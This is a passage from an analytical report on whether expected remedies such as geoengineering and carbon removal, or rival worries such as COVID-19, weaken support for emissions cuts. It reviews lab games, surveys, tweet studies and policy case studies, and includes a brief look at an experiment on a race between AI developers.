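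The rules made that fear reasonable. Even when the technology had only a 10% chance of working, 7% of players deployed it. If players decide independently, the chance that at least one of four will do so is about one in four. Without the technology, members of a group that has contributed 95 tokens keep 95% of what they have left, so contributing the last five gains them little. With it, they can expect to keep about 74%, because one player may deploy it and ruin everyone. Contributing five more tokens raises that to 100%, since a group that reaches the threshold never gets to the second stage.

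Real emissions cuts would give countries less reason to use solar geoengineering, but no level of cuts would take away a country's ability to spray particles. The game may therefore exaggerate how much fear of the technology would encourage cuts.

When the technology was 90% likely to work, average contributions were about 12 tokens lower than without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but only 48 people played the game with the technology available, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. This case is closest to the usual fear about moral hazard, which concerns people who think the remedy will almost certainly work.

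The players had good reason to contribute less. If all four gave nothing and one deployed the technology, each could expect 0.9 × 50 = 45 tokens, compared with 25 from full cooperation. Contributing less would have been rational substitution, as in the earlier worked example, and the players did too little of it. Most of what they contributed was wasted, because somebody nearly always deployed the technology.

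In an earlier game, the danger came from overuse. *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) put 120 students into groups of three, which changed every round. The students could invest up to 100 units each round in protecting their group. Some later gained a free technology that reduced any remaining losses. It always worked, but the players preferred different amounts of it, and too much was costly. The highest amount anyone in a group chose applied to all three members.

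In the first five rounds nobody had the technology, and investment averaged about 48 units in both sets of groups. In the remaining ten rounds it averaged 41 units among players with the technology and 33 among those without. The technology seems to have slowed the decline in cooperation that is common in such games, but it did not raise investment above its starting level. Some of the difference might also come from the change of rules itself, since the comparison players kept playing the same game.

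Players had good reason to fear overuse. On average, groups ended up with about 25% more of the technology than was best for them, usually because of the player who wanted the most. The other players could reduce both the need for the technology and the harm it might do by investing more in the first stage.

### When a policymaker expects complacency

In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022), Andrews and colleagues had a single player, the "policymaker", decide whether to use geoengineering. The other players were "citizens", who decided how much to contribute to preventing the disaster. According to Cherry's description of the game, geoengineering could fail but could not make matters worse.

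The citizens kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But the policymakers expected them to contribute less and so did not use it, which left everyone worse off than if they had. Andrews and colleagues call this "moral hazard anticipation".

Suppose, for example, that the citizens' own efforts prevent the disaster half the time, and that the technology, if used, also works half the time. If the citizens keep contributing, the two together prevent the disaster 75% of the time. If they stop, the technology alone prevents it 50% of the time, the same as their efforts would without it. A policymaker who expects them to stop therefore sees no reason to use the technology. If they would in fact have continued, the decision not to use it leaves the chance of disaster at 50% instead of 25%.

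A mistake like this can last, because a policymaker who never uses the technology doesn't find out how citizens would have responded. It is also easy to make, since many people in the earlier surveys expected geoengineering to make others complacent.

The policymakers in this game were ordinary participants with no voters, donors or budget to worry about, so real policymakers may behave differently. The result also doesn't mean that a policymaker should always ignore the risk of complacency. If the citizens had stopped contributing, withholding the technology would have done no harm.

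Much of the difference between the games comes from their rules. In both of Cherry's games, any player could use the technology in a way that hurt the others, so players had a reason to contribute more to protect themselves. Andrews's citizens lacked that reason because their technology could not hurt them, but they still had a reason to keep contributing because it might fail. None of the games offered a remedy that was certain to work and had no drawbacks, the case in which theory most clearly predicts that contributions will collapse.

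Players in these games also knew the exact rules, including the technology's chance of success when success was uncertain. This makes the results easy to interpret, but it means the games did not test overselling, which reduced support for emissions cuts the most in the survey experiments.

### A laboratory race between AI developers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) used a related design to study competition in AI. Pairs of participants played rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both chose between "Safe" development, which moved them forward one step, and "Unsafe" development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and tied players split the prize.

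Unsafe choices also created a risk that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. This risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers varied only this maximum.

Even when the maximum risk of a setback is high, companies are strongly tempted to choose Unsafe. Suppose one company chooses Unsafe once in a nine-round race and both otherwise choose Safe. That company finishes half a step ahead and wins 100 instead of 50. If the maximum risk is 90%, its own risk is only one-ninth of that, or 10%.

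Participants chose Unsafe often at every level of risk. The researchers had predicted that people would choose it less with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, but found no significant difference. People's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. In an unplanned analysis, people were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage it, but the evidence for this was less consistent.

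The experiment did not test whether a safeguard makes people careless, because each pair faced a single level of risk throughout. Nobody saw the risk fall or learned of a new protection. If people compensated for lower risk, pairs facing a maximum risk of 60% would have chosen Unsafe more often than pairs facing 90%, and there was no sign of that. The experiment also had no comparison group without a rival, so it can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour was due to competition. A setback hurt only the company that took the risk, whereas an accident with a real AI system could harm many people who had no part in the race.

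## The finite pool of worry and the test that COVID-19 provided

So far this report has covered other remedies that might weaken support for emissions cuts by reassuring people. A second threat might also weaken that support, by using up people's worry or attention instead. The finite pool of worry hypothesis concerns what people feel, while the finite pool of attention hypothesis concerns what they think, read and talk about.

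Early writing on the subject often did not distinguish between attention and worry. Weber, the psychologist most closely associated with the finite pool of worry, explained the idea in Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind* by saying that "we only have so much attention and worry to go around".

### Fourteen farmers in Argentina

Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer coined the term "finite pool of worry" in 1991, according to the Association for Psychological Science. The first test involving climate came from a small pilot project in the Argentine Pampas, reported in *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (Hansen, Marx and Weber, 2004). Farmers planned the crops for two farms described on paper and rated, from 0 to 10, how much they worried about politics, the weather and climate, the cost of supplies, and crop prices. They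 then saw a forecast of unfavourable weather and repeated the exercise. Their worry about climate rose and their worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed.

This evidence is weak because only 14 farmers and three technical advisers took part in this round. Nobody did the exercise twice without a forecast, so we don't know how the ratings would have changed anyway. Later accounts can make the design sound stronger than it was. Ekinci and Van Lange (2023), in *Lost in between crises*, describe a separate control group, but in the original report the same people answered twice.

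Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, added that farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about climate. The correlation was −0.50 before the forecast and −0.47 after it. Neither was statistically significant, since a correlation among 14 people has to be at least about 0.53 in size. Even a significant correlation might only mean that some farms are more threatened by drought and others by taxes.

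Weber nevertheless took the farmers' example as a warning that campaigners who frighten people about warming might make them neglect other dangers. Weber also described a "single action bias", in which worried people do one thing about a danger, feel better and stop. In the same farming project, farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or to have signed up for crop insurance. This bias may explain the pattern, but farmers who can store grain and wait for a better price may also have less need of insurance.

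### The fall in concern after the 2008 crash

Most of the early support for the hypothesis came from the financial crisis. The share of Americans who saw climate change as a very serious problem fell from 47% in 2006 to 35% in 2009, according to Pew figures that Ekinci and Van Lange cite. Grist (2010) reported that Google searches for global warming fell when unemployment rose. In California, when a county's unemployment rate rose, fewer of its residents chose the environment as the most important policy issue. Weber attributed the drop in concern to the crash, and an earlier drop in 2001 to the September 11 attacks.

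Some of this evidence is a poor measure of worry. Google searches measure attention. A question about the single most important issue makes people choose, so one concern can gain only at another's expense. If someone's worry about the environment stays at 6 out of 10 while their worry about jobs rises from 5 to 8, their answer changes from the environment to jobs. The Pew figures are better evidence because people could call climate change very serious without ranking it against other concerns.

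But the Pew figures could have fallen for other reasons. Politicians may have changed what they said about climate change, and their supporters may have followed, an explanation Ekinci and Van Lange attribute to a 2017 study by Mildenberger and Leiserowitz. People who have lost income may also be less willing to pay for emissions cuts, and find it convenient to think the problem is smaller. Lorraine Whitmarsh, who studied British opinion in the same period, wrote that lower concern took the form of "doubt about the reality or severity of the issue". That sounds more like people doubting the problem because it is convenient than like people having a limited capacity for worry.

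Big Think's *The Economy, Climate Change, and Our Finite Pool of Worry* reported that belief in climate change might be rising again as the American economy recovered. Belief should recover with the economy under either explanation, so this doesn't show which one is correct.

### Worry during the pandemic

COVID-19 was a much better test because it was sudden, enormous and frightening, and people's views on climate didn't cause it. That made it a natural experiment, though an imperfect one, since the pandemic left no unaffected group for comparison. It also brought a recession and months of lockdown, either of which might have changed opinions by itself.

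Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, about three months into lockdown (*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, 2021). Answers to three of the four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. On four of five questions about whether climate change is real and caused by people, respondents had become very slightly more convinced.

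Evensen and colleagues also asked which was the bigger threat to the future, climate change or COVID-19. For the UK, 43% of respondents chose COVID-19 and 42% chose climate change. For the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. The word "future" probably led more people to choose climate change, since they could hope that the pandemic would be over in a year or two.

A survey this large, with the same people answering twice, would have detected any substantial fall. But the questions were about beliefs, and people can still believe that climate change is serious while worrying about something else. Evensen and colleagues accept that future studies should measure emotion more directly. They also note that school strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires took place between the two surveys and may have offset a drop in climate concern caused by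 the pandemic. They doubt this, because people who had heard about such events had not changed their views any more than others had.

Their preferred explanation is that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry since 2008. This may be true, but it makes the finite-pool hypothesis very hard to refute, because the hypothesis can then explain steady worry about climate change as well as falling worry.

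In *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*, Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) compared how worried 7,998 people in Norway said they were about climate change in January 2020, before the virus had reached the country, and in January 2021. Their worry fell by a small but statistically significant amount. The average for everyone who answered in each year, including those who answered only once, fell from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. People born in 1980 or later showed no significant change.

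Gregersen and colleagues then tested whether climate worry had fallen more among people who were more afraid of the virus. In a subgroup of 2,065 they found no such relationship, either for fear of catching the virus or for fear that a relative would. This is the most direct test of the mechanism in these studies. Nobody in Norway had much reason to fear infection in January 2020, so a person's fear a year later is a fair measure of how much worry the pandemic had added. If that worry had drawn on a finite pool, the most frightened people should have lost the most climate worry.

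The test has two weaknesses. Norway had few cases and most people there were not very worried about catching the virus themselves, so the pandemic may have added too little worry to reduce worry about climate change. The researchers also asked this subgroup only about infection, so they might have missed people who worried far more about something else, such as losing a job.

### Worry and attention measured side by side

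Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, tested both hypotheses together in the United States, Italy and China. They collected about 15,000 survey responses in Dallas, New York, Milan, Rome, Shanghai and Beijing from December 2019 to August 2020. They also gathered 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, according to their first report of the work (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020). They concluded that as COVID-19 spread, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less.

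The supplement to that first version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, gives the survey results behind this conclusion. The figures below are the change in people's ratings for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of daily cases. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, a one-unit rise is about a 2.7-fold increase in cases.

| Threat | Worried about it | Thought about it | Talked about it |
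|---|---|---|---|
| The economy | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Jobs | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Climate change | +0.01 | −0.01 | no clear change |
| Terrorism | no clear change | −0.02 | −0.01 (borderline) |

The pattern matches the conclusion, but the climate effects are tiny. Even if cases rose a thousandfold, worry about climate change would go up by only about 0.07 points, and thinking about it would go down by about as much. The survey is good evidence that worry did not collapse when cases surged, but only very weak evidence that it grew.

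In the same analysis, however, worry about climate change fell by about 0.001 points a day regardless of the number of cases. Allowing for rounding, that adds up to between 0.1 and 0.4 points over the nine months, more than the rise associated with cases. Worry about terrorism also fell, but worry about the economy did not. Sisco and colleagues treated the decline as separate from the pandemic. But months of living with COVID-19 could have produced the same pattern by gradually reducing people's other worries, whatever the day's case count.

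The British respondents' worry for their own families, the Norwegian average and the drift in the six cities all point to a small decline in worry, so "worry did not fall" is slightly too strong. Any of these declines could have causes other than the pandemic, and the one in Norway was unrelated to fear of infection. But the studies do rule out, at least in these countries, the large drop in worry that the hypothesis had led people to expect.

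### The fall in attention

Attention to climate change fell early in the pandemic. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) analysed every link that people in the United States shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate content dropped by 80% as the virus spread in the spring of 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, then fell again.

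Evensen's team found a similar drop among 124 million tweets from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% from March to August 2020. This fall is larger than the pandemic would have caused just by adding a new subject. Even if a quarter of all tweets had suddenly been about the pandemic and every other subject had shrunk in proportion, climate's share would still have been about 0.11%. People dropped climate change more readily than other subjects. One likely reason is that lockdowns ended the mass marches that had given people something to tweet about.

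Smirnov and Hsieh counted tweets around the world that mentioned "climate change" and found about 8 million in 2019, 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021 (Stony Brook University, *When society worries about COVID, concerns about climate change subside*, 2022). Some decline was likely even without the pandemic, because strikes and protests made 2019 an unusually busy year. But they also found fewer climate tweets as COVID-19 cases and deaths increased, after allowing for media coverage, natural disasters and political events.

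They also argued that worry had fallen. When cases and deaths rose, the remaining climate tweets contained less fear, anger and negative language. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), a later study from Stony Brook and the University of Pennsylvania, reports the same pattern in nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years. The study presents these findings as a challenge to the surveys, which had mostly favoured a finite pool of attention.

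The emotional tone of tweets is a poor guide to how worried people are, because the people who tweet about a subject change from week to week. Suppose frightened people write 40 of every 100 climate tweets, and calmer accounts, such as those of research institutes, write the other 60. If the frightened people switch half of their tweets to COVID-19 while the other accounts carry on as before, the share of fearful climate tweets drops from 40% to 25% (20 of 80), even though nobody has become less afraid of climate change. To show that worry fell, researchers would need to follow the same accounts over time, and even then they would be measuring only what people chose to express.

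### How worry can last when attention does not

Attention is limited in a way that worry may not be. Worry, at least as surveys measure it, is more like a standing opinion. A parent may go a whole workday without thinking about a child's asthma, but would immediately say "very worried" if a colleague asked.

The surveys may therefore overstate how much worry was still active, because asking people how worried they are about climate change draws their attention to it. A survey can show that people still worry when asked, but not how often they worry unprompted or whether they worry enough to write to a politician.

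In the long run, less attention to a danger might also reduce worry about it. Someone who hears nothing about a danger for years may gradually stop fearing it, and young people may never learn to fear it. The small Norwegian decline fits this idea. Everyone in the country heard less about climate change in 2020, whether or not they feared infection, so a decline caused by fewer reminders would be unrelated to fear of the virus. However, Gregersen and colleagues had data from only two points in time, and they note that climate worry had reached a record high in Norway and several other countries by later surveys. If reduced attention did lower worry, the effect was brief.

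Lower attention can also do harm even if worry stays high, because people who would say they are worried if asked put little pressure on a government when they are not thinking about the issue.

### When one worry feeds another

The main rival to the finite pool of worry is the affect-generalisation hypothesis ("affect" is psychologists' word for feeling), the idea that worry about one threat spreads to others. The classic evidence is a 1983 study by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, in which raising people's sense of risk from one threat also raised it for others.

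Several COVID-19 surveys seem to support this. In a sample of 5,059 Americans from April 2020, Sisco and colleagues found that people who worried more about COVID-19 also worried more about climate change and were more supportive of climate action. In the six cities, people whose worry about the virus increased tended to worry more about climate change as well. In 28 European countries, Stefkovics and colleagues also linked fear of the virus to greater concern about the climate.

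A general tendency to worry can't fully explain the correlations in the American sample. Each extra point of worry about COVID-19 went with about half a point more worry about climate change, 0.17 points more about the economy, 0.07 points more about immigration, and no clear difference in worry about illegal immigration. A general tendency to worry should have raised all four by similar amounts, and so should a fear that spreads from one threat to any other.

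Politics may explain the pattern better. Americans who took the virus seriously in the spring of 2020 were often the same people who took climate scientists seriously. Sisco and colleagues adjusted for party and ideology, but a few survey questions can't measure everything that makes a person trust scientists or government. The link between worry about COVID-19 and support for climate policy was more than four times as strong in the United States as in China, which also suggests that something particular to American politics contributed to the link.

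An experiment can separate these explanations by randomly assigning who gets the extra worry. Ekinci and Van Lange ran one with 402 people in the UK in May 2021. Half read a gloomy article about the pandemic and wrote down what worried them most about it. The other half read about the history of doors and wrote down what they would look for in a new one. Everyone then said how much of a possible £10 bonus they would give to an environmental charity working on climate change.

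The pandemic article made people more anxious. They averaged 47 on a 100-point anxiety scale, compared with 36 for those who read about doors. The article had no visible effect on their donations. The estimated difference was 5 pence, and the true effect was probably between a decrease of 56 pence and an increase of 65 pence. Their intentions to act for the environment didn't change significantly either. In a second experiment with 400 people, the same article had no significant effect on willingness to help refugees.

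These results count against a strong effect in either direction. They don't show directly what happened to climate worry, because Ekinci and Van Lange measured people's general anxiety and their willingness to act. The comparison group had also been living with the pandemic for over a year, so the article could add only a little to what participants already felt. People who felt closer to the pandemic gave more to the charity, which the researchers regard as a hint that worry spreads from one threat to another. But the researchers hadn't assigned them to feel that way, and they may already have been more caring or more anxious.

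By contrast, *Credible Threat* (Bostrom and colleagues, 2020) reports an online experiment in which American participants tended to support policies against whichever threat they had just been considering, the pandemic or climate change. Bostrom and colleagues took this as a sign of a finite pool of worry. Limited attention could explain it at least as well, since people may favour spending on whatever is on their minds without fearing the other threat any less.

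### Evidence from the war in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave researchers another frightening event to study. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) used a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainian adults from autumn 2023. Respondents rated how much the war had affected their lives, from 0 to 10, and said how worried they were about suffering bad weather linked to climate change in the next three years.

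| Effect of the war on the person's life | Number of people | Share with high climate worry |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively low (0 to 5) | 444 | 44% |
| Significant (6 to 9) | 518 | 40% |
| "My life changed completely" (10) | 1,052 | 56% |

Błaszczyk and Dyczek found that the people hurt most by war worried most about the climate. If war used up people's worry, this group should have worried least. After adjusting for age, sex and region, its odds of high rather than low climate worry were 2.35 times those of the least affected group. Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that only a severe shock makes people more alert to other dangers, which would explain why the middle group was no more worried than the least affected one.

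That is possible, but some people tend to pick the ends of a scale, and answering "10" to one question and "very worried" to the next out of habit would produce the same table. The survey was also done only once, with no answers from before the war. And the war itself made the weather more dangerous. A storm or a cold winter is a much greater threat to someone whose heating depends on a bombed power station, so worrying more about the weather could be a sensible response to the war.

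Experiments in countries outside the fighting have given conflicting results. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe a European experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which messages that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression produced less support for climate policy than messages about climate change alone. This does not show whether the war reduced support or the climate-only message raised it. In Germany, Rinscheid and Koos found that the war did not make people less willing to support climate action.

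### Two threats or two sides of one issue?

All this evidence concerns threats that people treat as separate issues. Pandemics and climate change have different ministries, reporters and experts. It is less clear whether the evidence applies to two risks within the same issue, such as two kinds of harm from one technology.

Worries might compete less in that case. In Sisco's surveys, COVID-19 raised worry most about the economy and jobs, and news and social media attention to them also rose, because the pandemic was putting people out of work. When one danger causes another, or both have the same cause, a story about the first is partly a story about the second. Terrorism had no such connection with the virus. It lost attention, and worry about it hardly changed with the number of cases.

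Climate change falls somewhere in between. Bostrom and colleagues found that Americans saw it and the pandemic as similar in many ways. That similarity could have prevented the drop in climate worry that a less similar threat would have caused. Sisco and colleagues tested this and found that perceived similarity explained only part of the link between worry about the pandemic and worry about climate change.

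However, two risks might compete more for attention when they belong to the same issue. Risks from the same technology need the same specialist reporters and parliamentary committee, and often the same regulator. Campaigners for each risk may also tell the public that the other is a distraction. Hardly anyone had reason to say this about COVID-19 and climate change.

A pandemic is immediate and climate change is slow, so these studies show whether worry about an urgent danger reduces worry about a more distant one. Worry about the distant danger might not reduce worry about the urgent one in the same way. To find out, researchers have to raise concern about the distant risk in a randomly chosen group and then ask participants about each risk separately, as some have now done with headlines about AI.

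## The record of climate policy: did expected remedies delay emissions cuts?

Polls, donations and tweets show how the public responds to a second remedy or a second threat, but ministries, companies and climate modellers write the climate plans. Suppose an official has to show how a country will reach net zero by 2050, meaning that it will remove as much greenhouse gas as it still emits. The plan is 30 million tonnes short, so the official adds 30 million tonnes of carbon removal. The plan now balances, and no cement works has to close. A survey experiment would not detect this change because nobody's opinion has changed.

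Researchers call it mitigation deterrence when people cut emissions less, or later, because they expect or pursue another measure, usually carbon removal. Many climate plans make this possible. Markusson, Buck and colleagues report in *Carbon removal and the empirics of climate delay* that net zero pledges covered nearly 90% of national emissions by February 2024.

### How future removal permits higher emissions now

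Much of the expectation comes from integrated assessment models, which researchers use to find the cheapest way of keeping warming below a limit. Each limit implies a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the world can still emit. In a model that includes carbon removal, the world can exceed the budget and remove the excess later.

Removing carbon dioxide later looks cheap because modellers discount future costs. At a discount rate of 5% a year, removing a tonne in 50 years' time for $200 counts as only about $17 today, so cutting emissions now looks worthwhile only if it costs less than $17 a tonne. At 1%, the same removal counts as about $122, and many more cuts are worth making now.

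Grant and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios*, ran one such model with and without carbon removal. These are their results for a warming limit of 1.75°C and a discount rate of 5%:

| | With carbon removal | Without carbon removal |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 (billion tonnes) | 28.6 | 12.1 |
| New renewable power each year in the 2020s (gigawatts) | 330 | 930 |
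| Fossil fuels' share of final energy in 2030 | 65% | 37% |
| Average cost over the century (share of GDP) | about 1% | about 3% |

With a discount rate of 1%, emissions in 2030 were 20.1 billion tonnes with removal and 10.7 billion without.

If the removal arrives as planned, higher emissions in 2030 are a rational substitution and avoid a very abrupt change. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the path without removal would be disruptive and could hit poorer households hardest. The danger is that the extra emissions happen now, while the removal that justifies them is only assumed to happen in the 2050s and later.

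Government targets can have the same effect. A net target doesn't separate emissions from removals, so a country that plans more removal can emit more and still meet it. McLaren, Willis and colleagues add in *Attractions of delay* that the amount of removal a country "needs" is negotiable. Most people agree that some emissions are very hard to eliminate, but there is no fixed list of them. The more attractive removal looks, the easier it is for industries to argue that their emissions belong on the list.

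McLaren and colleagues discussed such mechanisms with 66 academics, business people, campaigners and others in nine workshops in 2018 and 2019. Many participants shared the concern about deterrence, though some who agreed that governments had delayed emissions cuts in the past struggled to accept that removal might be causing delay now. The workshops were good for finding out how deterrence might work, but they couldn't show how common it is, because the researchers had written deterrence into every scenario they gave participants.

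Promises of future technology have helped coal projects win approval. For years, governments approved new coal power stations on condition that they were "carbon capture and storage ready" (Green Alliance, *Wishful thinking about carbon removal is slowing down climate action*, 2020).

Carbon markets can explicitly substitute carbon removal for emissions cuts. In a market such as the European Union's Emissions Trading System (ETS), the authorities cap total emissions and companies trade permits under the cap. If someone receives a permit for removing a tonne of carbon dioxide, a factory can buy that permit and emit a tonne more.

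Companies and governments already do something similar with carbon credits, which represent emissions that a project elsewhere has supposedly avoided or removed. *The EU's 2040 Climate Target* (Brad, Schneider and Necker Velez, 2026) reports that crediting schemes have delivered less than a fifth of the promised reductions. If a company uses 100 credits instead of cutting 100 tonnes, and the projects behind them avoid or remove only 20 tonnes, net emissions are 80 tonnes higher than the accounts show.

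This is probably the closest thing in the record to a measurement of mitigation deterrence. But it covers projects that avoid emissions as well as those that remove carbon, and a purchase counts as deterrence only if the buyer would otherwise have cut its own emissions. A company that bought credits voluntarily may never have intended to make those cuts.

### What the temperature estimates mean

*Beyond ‘doing both’* (2026), by Nils Markusson and two colleagues, warns that mitigation deterrence "could be causing" the world to overshoot the 1.5°C limit by 0.3 to 1.5°C. It cites a 2020 estimate by Duncan McLaren and the study by Grant and colleagues for this range. Both calculated what would happen if deterrence occurred on a large scale and did not measure deterrence that had already happened.

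McLaren added up the carbon that could reach the atmosphere by 2100 in three ways:

| Source of extra carbon | Main assumption | Billion tonnes of carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution and failure | About 70% of planned removal replaces emissions cuts, and none of it ever arrives | 50 to 229 |
| Rebounds | Removal causes new emissions, for example when oil companies use captured carbon dioxide to extract more oil | 25 to 134 |
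| Imagined offsets | People skip expensive cuts because they expect someone to remove the carbon later | 182 to 297 |

The third row gives the largest and most speculative figure. McLaren took all the cuts likely to cost more than $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide, subtracted the emissions that the carbon budget still allows and those that removal would offset, and assumed that nobody makes the remaining cuts.

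The total is 371 to 545 billion tonnes. The low ends of the rows add up to less than 371 because a scenario with little removal leaves more expensive cuts for people to skip. With a mid-range estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon, the total would add 0.6 to 0.9°C of warming. The 1.4°C figure, which McLaren and colleagues later described as the worst case, requires both the largest total and the strongest response, and is slightly below the 1.5°C at the top of the quoted range.

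McLaren meant to describe a plausible worst case and deliberately left out ways removal might help emissions cuts, such as by making carbon capture cheaper for factories. The result is a reason to take precautions, but it doesn't measure how many cuts anyone has abandoned.

In one model run, Grant and colleagues assumed that planners cut emissions slowly in each decade because they expected large-scale carbon dioxide removal in the next, but that the removal never arrived. By 2100 the modelled world had exceeded its carbon budget by more than 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and its temperature target of 1.75°C by about 0.3°C. The researchers assumed that planners would keep making the same mistake, so the run can't show whether real planners do.

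Real emissions cuts have been slower than this model would predict from reliance on removal alone. At the start of that run, when planners were counting fully on removal, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 25% over the 2020s. Countries' current pledges would produce a much smaller fall by 2030, even if every country kept them. Either governments are counting on removal more heavily than the model's planners did, or much of the delay has other causes.

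Official plans point towards other causes of delay. *The carbon dioxide removal gap* found that countries propose less removal than model scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C include. Politicians might still have vague hopes of removal that they leave out of their plans, but these are very hard to distinguish from ordinary reluctance to impose costs.

### Two cases with little sign of moral hazard

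In Issues in Science and Technology, Bodansky and Parker examined two real episodes and concluded that fears of moral hazard had not come true.

The first was ocean iron fertilisation, a form of carbon removal. Algae in much of the open ocean lack iron, so adding some makes them grow and absorb carbon dioxide. When they die, part of that carbon sinks into the deep ocean. The idea dates from 1988 and at first looked like a complete answer to global warming. Critics warned that even harmless field trials would create moral hazard. Researchers ran more than a dozen trials anyway, and the results cast doubt on how much carbon the method would store and raised concerns about side effects. Policymakers and funders then turned to other methods. In a later study, fewer than 10% of experts who favoured several kinds of carbon removal wanted to include iron fertilisation.

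Bodansky and Parker argue that research prevented moral hazard here, because without the trials governments might have gone on believing in an easy fix. In terms of the earlier worked example, research gave people a more accurate estimate of the share of the damage the remedy would prevent. Their argument is a good one for testing remedies, but it depends on the tests going badly. Good results might have made the method more tempting, and Bodansky and Parker accept that research on solar geoengineering could have that effect. The episode also doesn't show whether anyone postponed emissions cuts while the idea still looked promising.

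Their second case was the United Kingdom in the 2010s. In 2009 the Royal Society gave the government a thorough report on geoengineering that recommended spending £100 million on research. A parliamentary inquiry followed, and the government funded three projects on solar geoengineering. Conservatives led the government for most of the next decade and might have been expected to prefer a technical fix to more regulation. But the government didn't renew the projects when they ended in 2014. By 2021 emissions had fallen by more than 30% since the report, and the country had a legally binding net zero target.

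This is fairly good evidence that learning about solar geoengineering doesn't make a government give up on emissions cuts. It is weaker evidence about smaller effects, because emissions can fall for unrelated reasons, such as the replacement of coal power. The government also never adopted solar geoengineering as policy, so it had no such remedy to rely on. Bodansky and Parker count the net zero target as a sign of ambition, but such a target lets carbon removal be used in place of emissions cuts.

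### Cases that point the other way

Markusson and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, based on six studies of carbon removal in Europe. In one of them, Inge-Merete Hougaard examines biochar, a kind of charcoal that stores carbon when farmers mix it into soil. Biochar has a large role in Danish climate policy, although nobody knows whether producers can make enough of it. Hougaard argues that this role allows Denmark to continue intensive livestock farming. If the biochar doesn't arrive, the emissions from that farming won't be offset as planned.

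Alina Brad and Etienne Schneider found that EU countries can use carbon absorbed by forests and farmland to offset some of their emissions from transport and other sectors. Stanley's study of forestry found that more accurate measurement let landowners sell more carbon credits without storing any more carbon. Petrochemical companies described a future in which carbon captured from the air replaces oil as the raw material for plastics, which spared them from planning to make less plastic.

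In these cases, delay could happen without anyone intending it. Danish farmers, officials and biochar companies could each support biochar for their own reasons and still, together, reduce the pressure on farming to change.

The cases show clearly that rules and plans allow removal to replace cuts, but they are weaker evidence that it has done so. Markusson and colleagues describe the collection as confirming deterrence, though much of their summary is about risks and potential. They write that promoting removal reduces the pressure to cut emissions "or introduces risks of this happening", which are very different findings. In the British biochar study, for instance, the lack of agreed standards had so far kept a substantial market from developing, so there was little trade in credits that could have replaced cuts.

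They also argue that deterrence is part of how the whole economy works and that researchers can't isolate it in a single piece of evidence. This argument has some merit, because lobbying, accounting rules and hopes about technology reinforce one another. But if no isolated piece of evidence can show that deterrence is happening, it is hard to see what could show that it isn't.

The disagreement arises partly because the evidence concerns different remedies. The British case was about solar geoengineering, which doesn't appear in national emissions accounts, so no ministry could use it to meet a target. The European studies were about carbon removal, which does appear in those accounts, often with a tonne removed counting the same as a tonne never emitted. Governments could therefore have let the prospect of carbon removal delay emissions cuts without doing the same for solar geoengineering.

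### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe the policy that a government would have made if the remedy had never come up. The United Kingdom cut its emissions by just over 30%. If it would have cut them by 35% over the same period without hearing of geoengineering, the idea delayed cuts, but if it would have managed only 25%, the idea encouraged them. Bodansky and Parker admit that the actual fall is consistent with both possibilities. Similarly, without biochar, Denmark's government might have asked farmers to keep fewer animals, or it might have set them a weaker target. The approvals for "capture ready" coal plants count as deterrence only if governments would otherwise have refused some of them.

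Researchers can't randomly assign some governments to hear about carbon removal and keep others as a control group, as they would in an experiment. They could still get better evidence by following particular decisions. If the drafts of a climate plan showed that officials deleted a planned cut on the same day they added an equal amount of removal, that would be much stronger evidence than a plan that merely contains both. Researchers could also compare two similar industries before and after the authorities let one of them use removal credits. If that industry's investment in cleaner equipment fell relative to the other's, this would suggest that the credits deterred investment, provided that nothing else had changed for only one of them.

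### Separate targets

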